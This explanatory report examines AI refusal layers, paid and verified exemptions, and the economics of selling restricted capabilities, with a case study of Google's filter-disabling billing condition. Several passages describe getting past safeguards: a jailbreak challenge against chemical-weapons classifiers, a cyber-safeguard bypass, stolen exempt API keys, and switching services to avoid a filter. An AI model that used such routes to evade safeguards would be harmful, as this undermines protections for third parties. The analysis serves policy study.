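# Paid Access, Customer Exemptions and AI Refusals

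## How AI refusals and access tiers work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large AI models. People use the models through chat products, either free or by subscription. Businesses can also use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model. A request for working malware, or for a way to grow a dangerous virus, usually ends in a refusal, meaning that the model or the system around it declines, or a weaker model answers instead.

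An AI system may refuse a request from a member of the public but answer the same request from an approved customer, because the customer has paid, proved their identity or signed a contract. Some of these exemptions correct a mistake, since blocking a vaccine researcher protects nobody, while others may simply be for sale. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how refusals work, because a provider can relax some parts of the system for one customer much more easily than other parts.

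### The layers that can stop a request

The innermost layer is trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the habit then sits in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an account of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gives credential theft and exploits for unauthorised access as examples of what OpenAI trains its model to turn down. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

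Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that read requests or answers and block or flag those that look like misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one for Fable 5, a model it released to the general public in June 2026. Staff write rules that separate allowed from restricted content, use the rules to produce training examples, and train the classifier on those examples. Anthropic's classifiers check every request to its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, as well as files, search results and anything else the model reads. A user can therefore trigger a classifier without typing anything suspicious, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns.

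When a model refuses a request, the API sends the developer an ordinary response with a label for the reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five labels: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict help with competing models, so at least one kind of refusal already protects the company's business. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, including biology refusals but not cyber refusals. It says the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that the billed categories have few false alarms.

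When a classifier flags a request, the system may pass it to a weaker model, which is called fallback. By August 2026, flagged biology questions to Fable 5 went to the less capable Opus 5. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's Codex used the same method in April 2026, sending high-risk cyber requests to the older GPT-5.2 and showing the user a notice. For one category, frontier AI development, Anthropic at first limited the quality of Fable 5's answers without telling users, so they could not appeal. It reversed that policy in June 2026 after an outcry that the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog.

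The last layer is later review of stored traffic, which comes too late to stop the first harmful answer but can stop a campaign that runs for weeks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because no user is waiting for an answer. OpenAI's *Your data* says that the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, the company may suspend a whole organisation's access to the model, or only one end user's if the organisation labels its users separately.

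Getting past the real-time layer takes work. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early set of classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic then deployed smaller classifiers designed to block fewer harmless requests, and these may have been easier to get past as a result.

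### Dual use and false refusals

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In computer security, a defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious may send exactly the same request as a criminal who needs one to break in. Even a better classifier cannot tell them apart from the text alone, which is the best argument for looking at the customer as well.

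The other problem is the false refusal, in which the system turns down a legitimate request. Providers cause some of these on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. At launch, Fable 5's margin was so wide that the model turned away almost all biology questions. A revision in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, although virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier.

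After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding work more often than before. Many of the people affected are paying customers, and some of them can switch to another provider.

### What a provider can switch off for one customer

Classifiers are the easiest layer to remove because they run outside the model, so a provider can apply them to one account and skip them for another. In May 2025, Anthropic was already letting some customers use models without the real-time classifiers if "their legitimate business needs require this", after vetting them by hand. Anthropic extended this approach with Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model sold with more or fewer safeguards. Removing a classifier also removes the automatic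 switch to a weaker model that it triggers. Ordinary users of Claude, Anthropic's chat product, can turn off this switch, but the conversation then pauses when a classifier blocks a request.

A provider can also give up the ability to review a customer's activity later. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its monitoring logs, for example through zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store requests and answers. Anthropic also exempts some customers from its own data retention rule. OpenAI partly makes up for the lost review. It says it blocks individual suspicious cyber requests from ZDR customers, in addition to the suspensions that apply to everyone.

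Trained refusal is harder to vary between customers, because everyone who uses a model shares its weights. Companies usually get around this by offering a different model. OpenAI's verified access for security work includes models that it trained for that work and that require separate approval, according to its *Changelog*. When the model stays the same, some refusals remain even for exempt customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns approved customers that they may still encounter model refusals and classifier blocks in work that their approval allows.

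An exempt account is worth stealing because the thief would not have to work around the AI's refusals. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed abuse of trusted users' exemptions as one way an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon. It thought this unlikely, but it hired outside firms to watch black markets for leaked API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software), particularly those from exempt organisations.

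### Payment, verification and contract

Companies widen access on the basis of payment, verified identity and purpose, or contract, and often combine these. In a paid unlock, payment alone opens a restricted capability and nobody checks the purpose. Trusted access programmes reduce refusals for customers whose identity and purpose the provider has verified. In a customer exemption, the provider relaxes or removes a safeguard for a class of customer and sets out the conditions in a contract.

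One request can involve all three. Suppose a bank's security team asks Claude to write a working exploit for a flaw in the bank's payment server, to prove that the flaw needs fixing. From an ordinary account, the request would probably trigger a cyber classifier. The bank can apply for Red Team Access, one of three levels in Anthropic's verification programme for security work.

The bank must first be a paying customer, because the programme excludes free accounts and this level requires an Enterprise or API account. Next it must give Anthropic its business registration number and proof of a security programme, such as a current certificate. It must also provide evidence of the testers' skill and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, the bank must accept the programme's terms, which by default limit access to the bank's own systems. Anthropic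 also caps approved users at 75 and requires data retention unless the bank already has an exemption.

Exemptions from the ordinary safeguards require both a paid subscription and an approved application. At every access level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

### Spending-based usage tiers

API customers also belong to usage tiers, which are easy to confuse with these programmes because both sort customers into levels. Usage tiers mostly determine how much a customer can use the service. The table lists the levels in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits* as of late 2026.

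| Company and tier | How an organisation qualifies | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Location in a supported country | $100 |
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total credit purchases | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total credit purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total credit purchases | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Automatic, from usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | Automatic, from usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
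| Anthropic Scale | Automatic, from usage history and account standing | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Custom | Arrangement with Anthropic's account team | None |

OpenAI recently cut its paid tiers from five to three, not counting the free tier. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Usage Tiers Drop to Three, and the Decisions API Opens* (2026) reported the change, and OpenAI's changelog entry of 6 October 2026 confirms it. The details of the old system are less certain. Digital Matters repeated another outlet's figures, which gave thresholds of $5 to $1,000 and waits of 7 to 30 days for the upper four tiers. A payment schedule in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Tier 5 API Access for Load Testing and Production Deployment*, fits those figures, reaching the top tier on day 31 after $1,001 in payments. The top tier now costs half as much to reach, and OpenAI's current guide lists no waiting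 period.

An older Anthropic help page shows that customers used to move up to the second tier once they had bought $40 of credit. Now "there's no deposit or purchase that moves you up", according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*. To prevent fraud and abuse, Anthropic may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower limits.

A higher tier lets a customer send more text to the models. At OpenAI, an organisation on the Build tier can send its main models 1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per minute, and one on Grow can send 40 million. A higher tier does not directly reduce refusals, and OpenAI states that reaching a threshold does not give access to every model. Tiers and refusals may be indirectly linked at Anthropic, which says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its work on reducing mistaken blocks.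 Anthropic does not list the signals, but if a long record of spending were one of them, money would influence refusals without any formal programme.

### Four tests of refusal integrity

Refusal integrity is how far refusals depend on risk rather than revenue. The term and the four tests below are this report's working definition, not an industry standard.

1. The provider still refuses unapproved users. An exemption for a bank's testers should not reach other people through a shared account, a resold service or a general loosening of the default. Anthropic, for example, requires separate approval for each service that an approved firm offers to its own clients, and does not yet accept products that let those clients prompt the model. A classifier that stops flagging questions about blood tests has not failed this test, because those questions were never the risk.

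2. Approval depends on evidence of legitimate use, not on the amount paid. A programme can exclude free accounts and still pass. An independent researcher on an individual Claude subscription can apply for the lowest level of Anthropic's security programme. A minimum spend would fail, and so would an approval that came through because the account was large.

3. The provider monitors approved use and keeps it within its scope. Approval usually attaches to an account, while misuse happens in single requests. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that customer checks suit large, identifiable clients running long computing jobs much better than a stream of small requests, many of them generated by software. A provider that has approved a penetration tester (someone hired to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) therefore needs some way to notice when the tester turns to systems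 that nobody authorised. Without stored traffic this becomes much harder.

4. Safeguards do not loosen because customers threaten to leave.

The test about customers who threaten to leave is the hardest to apply. A company that narrows a classifier because it blocked harmless work makes the same change as one that gives in to a large client. Client complaints are also a common way to discover false refusals. Outsiders can look at who benefited and what the company measured. Anthropic's August biology update does fairly well here. It applied to Fable 5's users in general, and Anthropic consulted experts and checked that the new classifier still caught harmful and dual-use research. However, Anthropic gave a figure for the drop in fallbacks and only a general assurance about harmful requests.

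Independent checking is difficult too. Several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Some evaluators withheld prompts because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. Ansari examined twenty ways of controlling deployed AI models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Those fifteen are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates, and here that company also sells the exemptions.

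## What economics predicts when restricted capabilities are sold

A company that sells exemptions from its own refusals has to weigh the income from each customer against the harm that customer might do. Most of the harm would fall on other people, such as the owner of a hacked server. The company may therefore approve customers whom everyone else would want it to refuse. Less obviously, it may also refuse customers it ought to serve.

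### The seller's decision

Suppose a customer applies for a restricted capability such as exploit writing. Let *m* be the seller's margin on this customer, and *v* the value of the access to the customer before paying for it, both after subtracting the cost of running the model. With probability *q* the customer misuses the access and causes harm *H*, measured in dollars. The seller bears only a share *s* of that harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation. If the seller cares only about profit, it approves the customer when

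*m* > *q* × *s* × *H*

Society as a whole gains from the approval when

*v* > *q* × *H*

The price appears only in the seller's condition, because a payment just moves money from the customer to the seller.

Suppose misuse would cause $10 million of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the expected harm is $1,000. If the seller bears 10% of the harm, its expected cost is $100. The seller will sell access to a small firm that values it at $600 and earns the seller $200, although society loses $400 on average. But it will turn away a university researcher who is just as unlikely to misuse the model and values access at $5,000, because the researcher's cheap plan earns the seller only $50. Society then misses out on an expected gain of $4,000.

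The two conditions agree when *m*/*v* equals *s*, meaning the seller's share of the customer's value equals its share of the harm. The seller bears a tenth of the harm but receives a third of the small firm's value, so it is too lax with the firm. It receives only 1% of the researcher's value, so it is too strict with the researcher. At equal risk, a profit-seeking company will therefore lean towards approving lucrative accounts and refusing less profitable ones, even if nobody there decides to sell exemptions.

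These conditions leave out benefits to third parties. If the researcher's work leads to a vaccine, *v* should include its value to patients, so the refusal loses even more value. Applying the conditions also requires estimates of *q* and *H*, which may be little more than guesses for something like a pathogen.

### Price as a filter

Whether charging for a dangerous capability keeps out people who would misuse it depends on how much they would pay compared with everyone else.

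In a simple example, 10,000 people want access, and 100 of them are malicious and would each pay up to $1,000. The other 9,900 are legitimate users, and the most they would pay varies evenly between $0 and $200. If access is free, 1% of users are malicious. At $100, half of the legitimate users leave and all the malicious ones stay, which raises the malicious share to about 2%. At $180, it is about 9%. The number of malicious users is the same at all three prices, so charging prevents no harm and only drives away legitimate users.

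Screening applicants works much better. Suppose the seller keeps the price at $100 and adds a check that rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones. About 4,700 legitimate users and 10 malicious users remain, so the malicious share falls to about 0.2%.

The seller may still not want the check. It would lose about $34,000 in sales, or $375 for each malicious user stopped, before paying anyone to read the applications. If the seller bears 10% of the harm, the check pays for itself only when the average malicious user would do more than $3,750 of damage. For society, the main cost is the value lost by legitimate applicants who fail the check, about $410 for each malicious user stopped. When the average damage is between $410 and $3,750, the seller skips a check that would be worth having for society.

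If all 100 malicious users are instead casual abusers who would pay no more than $10, a price of $20 removes all of them. It also removes a tenth of the legitimate users, but they are the ones who value access least. xAI's paywall on image tools in its chatbot Grok could work as a safeguard in this way, or by making abusers easier to trace through their payment details.

Real misusers probably vary in how much they would pay. The table compares the original example with one in which 90 of the malicious users would pay only $10 and the other 10 would pay $1,000.

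| Price | Legitimate users left | Malicious share, all 100 determined | Malicious share, 90 casual and 10 determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $20 | 8,910 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| $100 | 4,950 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| $180 | 990 | 9.2% | 1.0% |

With the mixture, a small charge helps a lot, but any further increase makes things worse. A seller that wanted the most revenue would charge about $100 in either case, well above the price that filters best. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to know how much real attackers would pay. An attacker with a stolen card doesn't care about the price, and one with a stolen exempt account also avoids the check.

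### Selling one model in several versions

Economists call it versioning when a seller offers several forms of one product at different prices, so that customers sort themselves by how much they will pay. Sometimes the seller makes the cheaper form by damaging the better one. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) observes that many manufacturers do this, and that it can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of a DVD player that Sharp sold in two forms. Sharp made the cheaper one simply by hiding the button for an extra feature.

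An AI model with more refusals can be a damaged good in this sense. For example, suppose 100 ordinary customers would pay $20 a month for a model whether or not it refuses security questions, because they never ask any. Ten security teams would pay $500 for a model that answers such questions and $50 for one that refuses them. If the company sells only the full version, it earns the most by charging $500, which brings in $5,000 from the teams and leaves the ordinary customers without a model. If it also sells a refusing version at $20, it can charge the teams up to $470 for the full version before they switch to the cheaper one. It then earns $6,700, the teams save money, and the ordinary customers get a model.

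McAfee proved that selling a damaged version of a product alongside the full one is unprofitable if the damaged version is worth the same proportion of the full version's value to every buyer. Suppose the refusing model were worth 80% of the full one to everybody, or $16 to ordinary customers and $400 to the teams. To stop the teams from buying the cheaper version, the company would have to cut the price of the full one to $116. Its total income would be $2,760, much less than it could earn by selling only to the teams. Refusals suit versioning unusually well because they greatly reduce the model's value to a few professionals but barely affect its value to everyone else.

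This gives the company a reason to keep false refusals. Suppose a better classifier lets the ordinary version help with more harmless security work, raising its value to the teams from $50 to $150. The company can now charge only $370 for the full version, so fixing the mistake loses it $1,000 a month. A company that left the mistake in place could pass all four tests of refusal integrity, because the tests mostly detect safeguards that are too weak. It would still fail to meet the definition, because it would be letting revenue determine what the model refuses. By contrast, Anthropic's August 2026 biology update reduced mistaken blocks for Fable 5's ordinary users as well as for approved ones.

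### Structured access

Safety researchers recommend an arrangement that looks much the same from outside. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers of dangerous AI systems let people use them without handing over the software. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while preserving safe uses. The developer has to limit what users can do with the system and stop them from modifying it to remove those limits. Shevlane argued that cloud services suit this best, because the system stays on the developer's computers. A company can later withdraw a cloud customer's exemption, but it can't take back a downloaded model.

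Later proposals are more specific about who should get what. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which deals with AI for cyber defence, divides access schemes into those that promote access, those that manage it and those that deny it by default. The defenders it considers include critical organisations with immature security. They may well have little money for security, in which case a high price would shut out some of the defenders the scheme most needs to reach.

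*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ties access to how capable and dangerous the system is. Anyone could use the lowest tier, meant for education, anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, would require users to register and would record their use. Only vetted organisations with approved purposes could use the most capable systems, under contract and with full logging. A company could charge for access at any tier and still follow the scheme, as long as payment didn't replace the vetting.

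A company may restrict a model for safety, for profit or for both, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyzes the profit motive when an AI company also competes with its own customers, for example by selling a coding tool. Such a company can gain by keeping its strongest model from rivals. The predicted gain grows with the capability gap between the restricted and public models, and with the fraction of paying customers shut out. It lasts as long as the company holds the stronger model back.

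Besanson's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about a dozen partners in April 2026 while selling the weaker Opus 4.7 to everyone. Besanson puts the capability gap in cybersecurity at 25% to 40% and the share of customers shut out at 95%. The 95% figure looks too low, since Besanson also counts more than 300,000 business customers, but correcting it would hardly change the result. A more serious weakness is that the economic model includes only one AI provider, so it can't show how quickly a competitor with an equally strong AI model would erode the advantage.

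Besanson accepts that a closed release can be good for society if the withheld capability endangers outsiders. The model shows only that the company has a private reason to restrict access, whether or not the danger is real. Besanson therefore proposes that companies meet set conditions in advance if they want regulators to presume that a restricted release is a genuine safety measure.

### What formal models of moderation predict

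Economists have studied a similar problem on social media, where a platform decides which posts to remove and how to make money from the users who stay. In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) compared platforms funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions.

In the model, each user has a position between 0 (mild) and 1 (extreme) and writes posts that are equally extreme. More extreme users enjoy posting more, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a threshold and removes every post above it. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user and wants as many users as possible, while a subscription platform also sets a fee and cares how much each user will pay.

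The advertising platform is more likely to moderate at all. A subscription fee drives away mild users, and those who remain are less bothered by extreme posts, so the platform gains less by removing those posts. When the subscription platform does moderate, however, it is stricter, because a cleaner platform combined with a lower fee draws mild users back. With one set of illustrative values, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 0.71 for the advertising platform and 0.41 for the subscription platform. A planner maximizing users' total benefit would choose about 0.61, so paying customers lead to moderation that is too strict and advertising leads to moderation that is too loose.

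Liu and colleagues also looked at the written policies of 103 real platforms. Advertising platforms tended to have less restrictive policies, and the only two platforms that did no moderation relied mainly on subscriptions. Both patterns fit the model, though Liu and colleagues treat them as preliminary evidence.

The platforms in this model remove extreme posts because other users dislike reading them. One Claude customer never sees another customer's exploit code, so the exploit doesn't drive anyone away. The model therefore doesn't support the conclusion that charging for access will make AI companies strict. The planner's calculation also counts only the platform's users, whereas most victims of AI misuse are outsiders.

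The model's results on technology carry over better to AI companies. A subscription platform always wants a more accurate classifier, because accuracy raises both the number of users and the fee. An advertising platform may prefer an inaccurate classifier even if a better one costs nothing, because the errors let some extreme users stay. An AI company that charges for access has a similar reason to reduce false refusals, which annoy paying customers, although versioning gives it a reason not to. It has much less commercial reason to catch the harmful requests that its classifier misses, because the customers who send them don't complain.

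In the model, once a platform's classifier is good enough, the platform responds to further improvement by relaxing its standard, and the average post becomes more extreme. By analogy, a better AI classifier might reduce the number of blocks without reducing the number of harmful answers.

*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2025) adds advertisers' preferences to the analysis. In its model, unsafe posts damage advertisers' reputations, users may like or dislike those posts, and advertisements annoy users. The platform chooses how much to moderate and what to charge advertisers. It does nothing about unsafe posts if users enjoy them enough and advertisers lose little from appearing beside them. If users hardly care but advertisers would lose a lot, the platform removes more than would be best for society.

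Like the advertisers here, companies that build products on an AI model and worry about their reputations will pay for safeguards against harms that would damage them. That helps little when the paying customer causes the harm, a problem Meta has faced with scam advertisers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before they all compete for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the firm suffers but the supplier doesn't. The supplier still has some reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because the firms keep part of the benefit.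 Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety spending never makes the model less useful. That assumption is reasonable for wrong advice about a cancelled booking, which no customer wants, but it fails for refusals of dual-use requests, where the customer may be paying to have the safeguard removed. None of these models describes a seller of exemptions very closely, mainly because they largely or entirely leave out the harm a satisfied customer may do to other people.

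### Rivals with fewer refusals

A strict seller can't charge the full value of its exemption, because customers can go elsewhere. The security team in the earlier example values a full version at $500. If a rival sells a model without any checks for $200, and the team values it at $450, buying from the rival leaves the team $250 better off, so the strict seller can charge no more than $250. If the strict seller's application form takes $50 worth of staff time, the limit drops to $200. The rival's model may also be free, since some developers publish models that anyone can download and modify.

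Prices in the wider market suggest that a premium for special access won't last unless the seller stays ahead of competitors. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records a 600-fold fall in the price of AI text between 2020 and 2026. The best models kept large premiums, averaging 31.5 times, but new competitors limited those premiums.

When competition lowers the price, *m* shrinks, which should make the seller less willing to accept a risky customer. But the seller can also try to win customers back by loosening the safeguards, either for everyone or for the accounts most likely to leave. The fourth test covers that choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on release dates, because a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

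In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game leaves out lawyers, regulators and safety staff, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to develop unsafely than of how often companies do so. It still suggests watching companies that are losing customers more closely than the market leader.

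Madio and Quinn found that fiercer competition for users makes platforms moderate less, unless users dislike unsafe posts strongly enough. They mention Tumblr, a blogging site that lost nearly 30% of its traffic after banning pornography in late 2018. Part of their result comes from users' annoyance with advertisements, which paid AI services mostly don't have. Without that annoyance, their formula depends only on whether users like the unsafe material. Competition should therefore strengthen safeguards against things customers don't want, such as insults from a chatbot, and weaken those against things they do want, such as working exploits.

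A strict seller sometimes has a good reason to loosen its rules when a rival appears. If a criminal can get the same exploit from another model in five minutes, refusing to write it prevents very little harm, so *H* should include only the extra harm that the seller's approval makes possible. This argument is easy to abuse, because each company can point to the others, and all of them can end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted. The seller also needs evidence that the rival's model is as good at the dangerous task, because a customer threatening to leave has an incentive to exaggerate that model's ability.

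A seller can also make its refusals less irritating without loosening its restrictions. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to judge how models responded to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine models they examined rarely did this on their own. A partial answer won't satisfy a professional who needs the exploit itself, but it may keep many other customers from leaving.

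### Liability and reputation

Courts and regulators can change the seller's decision by raising *s*, the share of the harm that the seller bears. Banks, for instance, face penalties when their customer checks fail. In the earlier example of the small firm, the seller approved a customer whose expected harm exceeded the value of the access. If the seller had to pay for all the harm, its expected cost would rise from $100 to $1,000, and it would refuse.

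The customer who does the damage is a more obvious person to sue than the seller. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) showed that manufacturers should not be liable if customers can afford to pay for the harm they cause. If customers can't pay in full, and are otherwise alike, the best rule makes the manufacturer pay the rest. A large bank that misuses an AI model can compensate its victims, but an anonymous hacker probably can't or won't. The case for making the seller pay is therefore strongest for customers the seller has hardly checked.

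Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, reached a similar conclusion about platforms that connect harmful firms with users. When those firms can't pay for all the harm they cause, liability gives the platform a reason to raise its prices, which deters some of them, and to spend more on checking, which blocks others. The price-filter example shows that an AI company would need both, because a higher price deters casual abusers but only a check stops determined ones.

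Full liability can make the seller too strict. Suppose a customer values access at $3,000, would earn the seller $200 and is expected to cause $1,000 of harm. A seller that bears 10% of the harm rightly approves this customer, while one that bears all of it refuses, unless it can raise its price enough to cover the risk. One alternative is a negligence rule, under which the seller pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Hua and Spier found in *Platform Liability Rules* that negligence and strict liability both lead platforms to take the right precautions, but that negligence lets more customers take part when the platform charges a price and the victims are bystanders. For AI, a court would have to decide what counts as a reasonable check on someone who asks for an exploit.

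Some proposals would reduce *s* instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over harm from users' misuse. A weaker version would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The protection is meant to attract companies into a private system of oversight, which would then have to replace the threat of lawsuits. If that oversight were weak, it could be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer and a firm that adapts its technology, and in that model a low legal minimum for safety can reduce investment in safety.

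Reputation also raises *s*, but only if people learn which model the attacker used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. An exemption from data storage can make tracing harder, so it may reduce both the seller's expected losses and the chance of catching misuse.

Lawsuits and reputation are not enough to deter a company from contributing to the largest harms. If a company worth $100 billion contributes to a $1 trillion disaster, its losses can equal at most a tenth of the damage, whatever the law demands. Its *s* is therefore smallest for the misuse that would hurt the most people, so for capabilities that allow such misuse, the threat of paying afterwards is a poor substitute for checking customers beforehand.

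## Google and Microsoft: turning off filters for large cloud customers

In 2024, a company could get permission to turn off some of Google's AI safety filters by switching to monthly invoiced billing. The filters applied to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, on Vertex AI, a cloud service for businesses since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. A customer that tried to use the no-blocking setting got an error message that listed two ways to get access, which were changing to invoiced billing or joining an allowlist (a list of approved customers) through its Google account team. The full message appears in a forum thread, *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*. A developer who was only trying to run Google's evaluation tools posted the same wording in *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*.

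### What the setting turned off

The filters are classifiers that check Gemini's answers for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, each answer on Vertex AI gets one score for how likely it is to be harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, but "The robot slashed me up" describes worse violence.

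The customer chooses the score at which blocking starts. In mid-2024 the default was to block anything that scored medium or high, and the loosest setting open to every Vertex customer blocked only what scored high. The restricted setting, BLOCK_NONE, let every answer through these four filters but still sent customers the scores so they could do their own moderation.

Some customers had good reasons to want the filters off. A developer who asked Gemini for short descriptions of cities reported in *Strange behavior of Gemini* that the filter kept blocking Paris as sexually explicit, about 90% of the time with the model's randomness set to zero and about 30% with it set to one. Another developer, whose players choose a type of story, found that characters who merely flirted got a high score for sexual content, so even the loosest ordinary setting would have ruled out romance.

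### The billing condition

The rule was in place by May 2024. In the thread *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, the user Brotis complained that Gemini would not edit a novel with a fight scene, and a reply described both routes to BLOCK_NONE. A copy of the thread that included this reply was online by 21 May.

To qualify for invoiced billing, a customer must have been a registered business for at least a year, expect to spend at least $40,000 a year on Google Cloud, and be in a country where Google offers it. Brotis, who was writing the novel as a hobby, could not qualify. Google says there may be other requirements, but none of those it lists concerns AI. The $40,000 covers all Google Cloud services, so a shop that spent that much on storage could qualify without having used Gemini.

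A developer making a game in which Gemini writes the characters' conversations started the discussion *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*. Another participant, apparently not a Google employee, defended the rule, saying that invoiced billing "basically means they have a legal entity that they can hold responsible".

Google and Microsoft have some reason to let large cloud customers turn off filters. An established firm has assets and a reputation to lose, whereas someone with a stolen credit card can open another account the next day. Hay and Spier's work on manufacturers suggests that a seller can safely leave more responsibility to customers who can pay for the harm they cause. Knowing a company's registered name and address also makes it easier to hold it responsible if it uses Gemini to send thousands of abusive messages.

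But the game developer already had a legal entity, a limited liability company that then consisted only of himself, and he consulted a lawyer about his terms of service. He still failed the conditions because the company was new and spent too little. If Google had wanted to identify somebody to hold responsible, it could have asked firms of any size for registration documents.

The conditions make more sense as a credit check. Google bills invoiced customers after a month of service, so it wants customers that are likely to pay. A firm's ability to pay $3,300 a month is weak evidence of how it will use an unfiltered model.

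Holding a firm responsible also requires some record of what it did. A September 2025 version of Google's *Abuse monitoring* exempted customers with invoiced billing from prompt logging, the storage of suspicious requests for investigation. By then, customers no longer needed invoiced billing to turn off the filters on newer Gemini models, so the two privileges may not have overlapped for long. Even so, the exemption deprived Google of its best evidence of misuse by the customers that invoicing was supposed to make accountable.

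Another weakness is that the person typing the request is often not the customer, so knowing who the customer is doesn't identify that person. The game already had hundreds of players, and the developer worried that a few would ask it for something like bomb-making instructions.

He had planned to give trial players Google's default filters and loosen them for players who paid and clicked a box to say they were over 18. He had looked into proper age verification and found it close to impossible, so he planned to treat payment as rough evidence of age. Under a rule that checks only the business buying access, that business decides how to screen its own users.

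The restriction was also easy to avoid. Another user in Brotis's thread pointed out that Google AI Studio, the company's service for individual developers, allowed BLOCK_NONE without approval. Brotis turned the filters off there and found that the fight scenes worked. Some of the blocks in that thread had the reason "other", which none of the four settings controlled, so BLOCK_NONE would not have prevented them. Still, it is hard to see what harm Google prevented by restricting BLOCK_NONE on one service but not the other.

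In its *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form*, for a related product, Google asks what the application is for, who will see its output, whether the customer complies with child protection laws, and whether somebody monitors the output and can intervene. A customer that took the billing route to BLOCK_NONE could skip these kinds of questions. Google says customers approved through the form typically get access within three to five business days.

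### Off by default

On 24 September 2024, Google stopped applying the configurable filters by default to two new versions of Gemini 1.5. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) explained in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that this let developers choose the configuration that suited them best. Ahmed and Iyer (2025) reported in *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* that the filters were off by default on Vertex AI by February 2025. Google's current documentation lists "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model, but the change began before that model came out.

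The new default gave small customers free access to what large customers had got through their billing status. One developer wrote in *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?* that it would be handy for people who didn't want to "pay thousands in billings" to get around a poor moderator.

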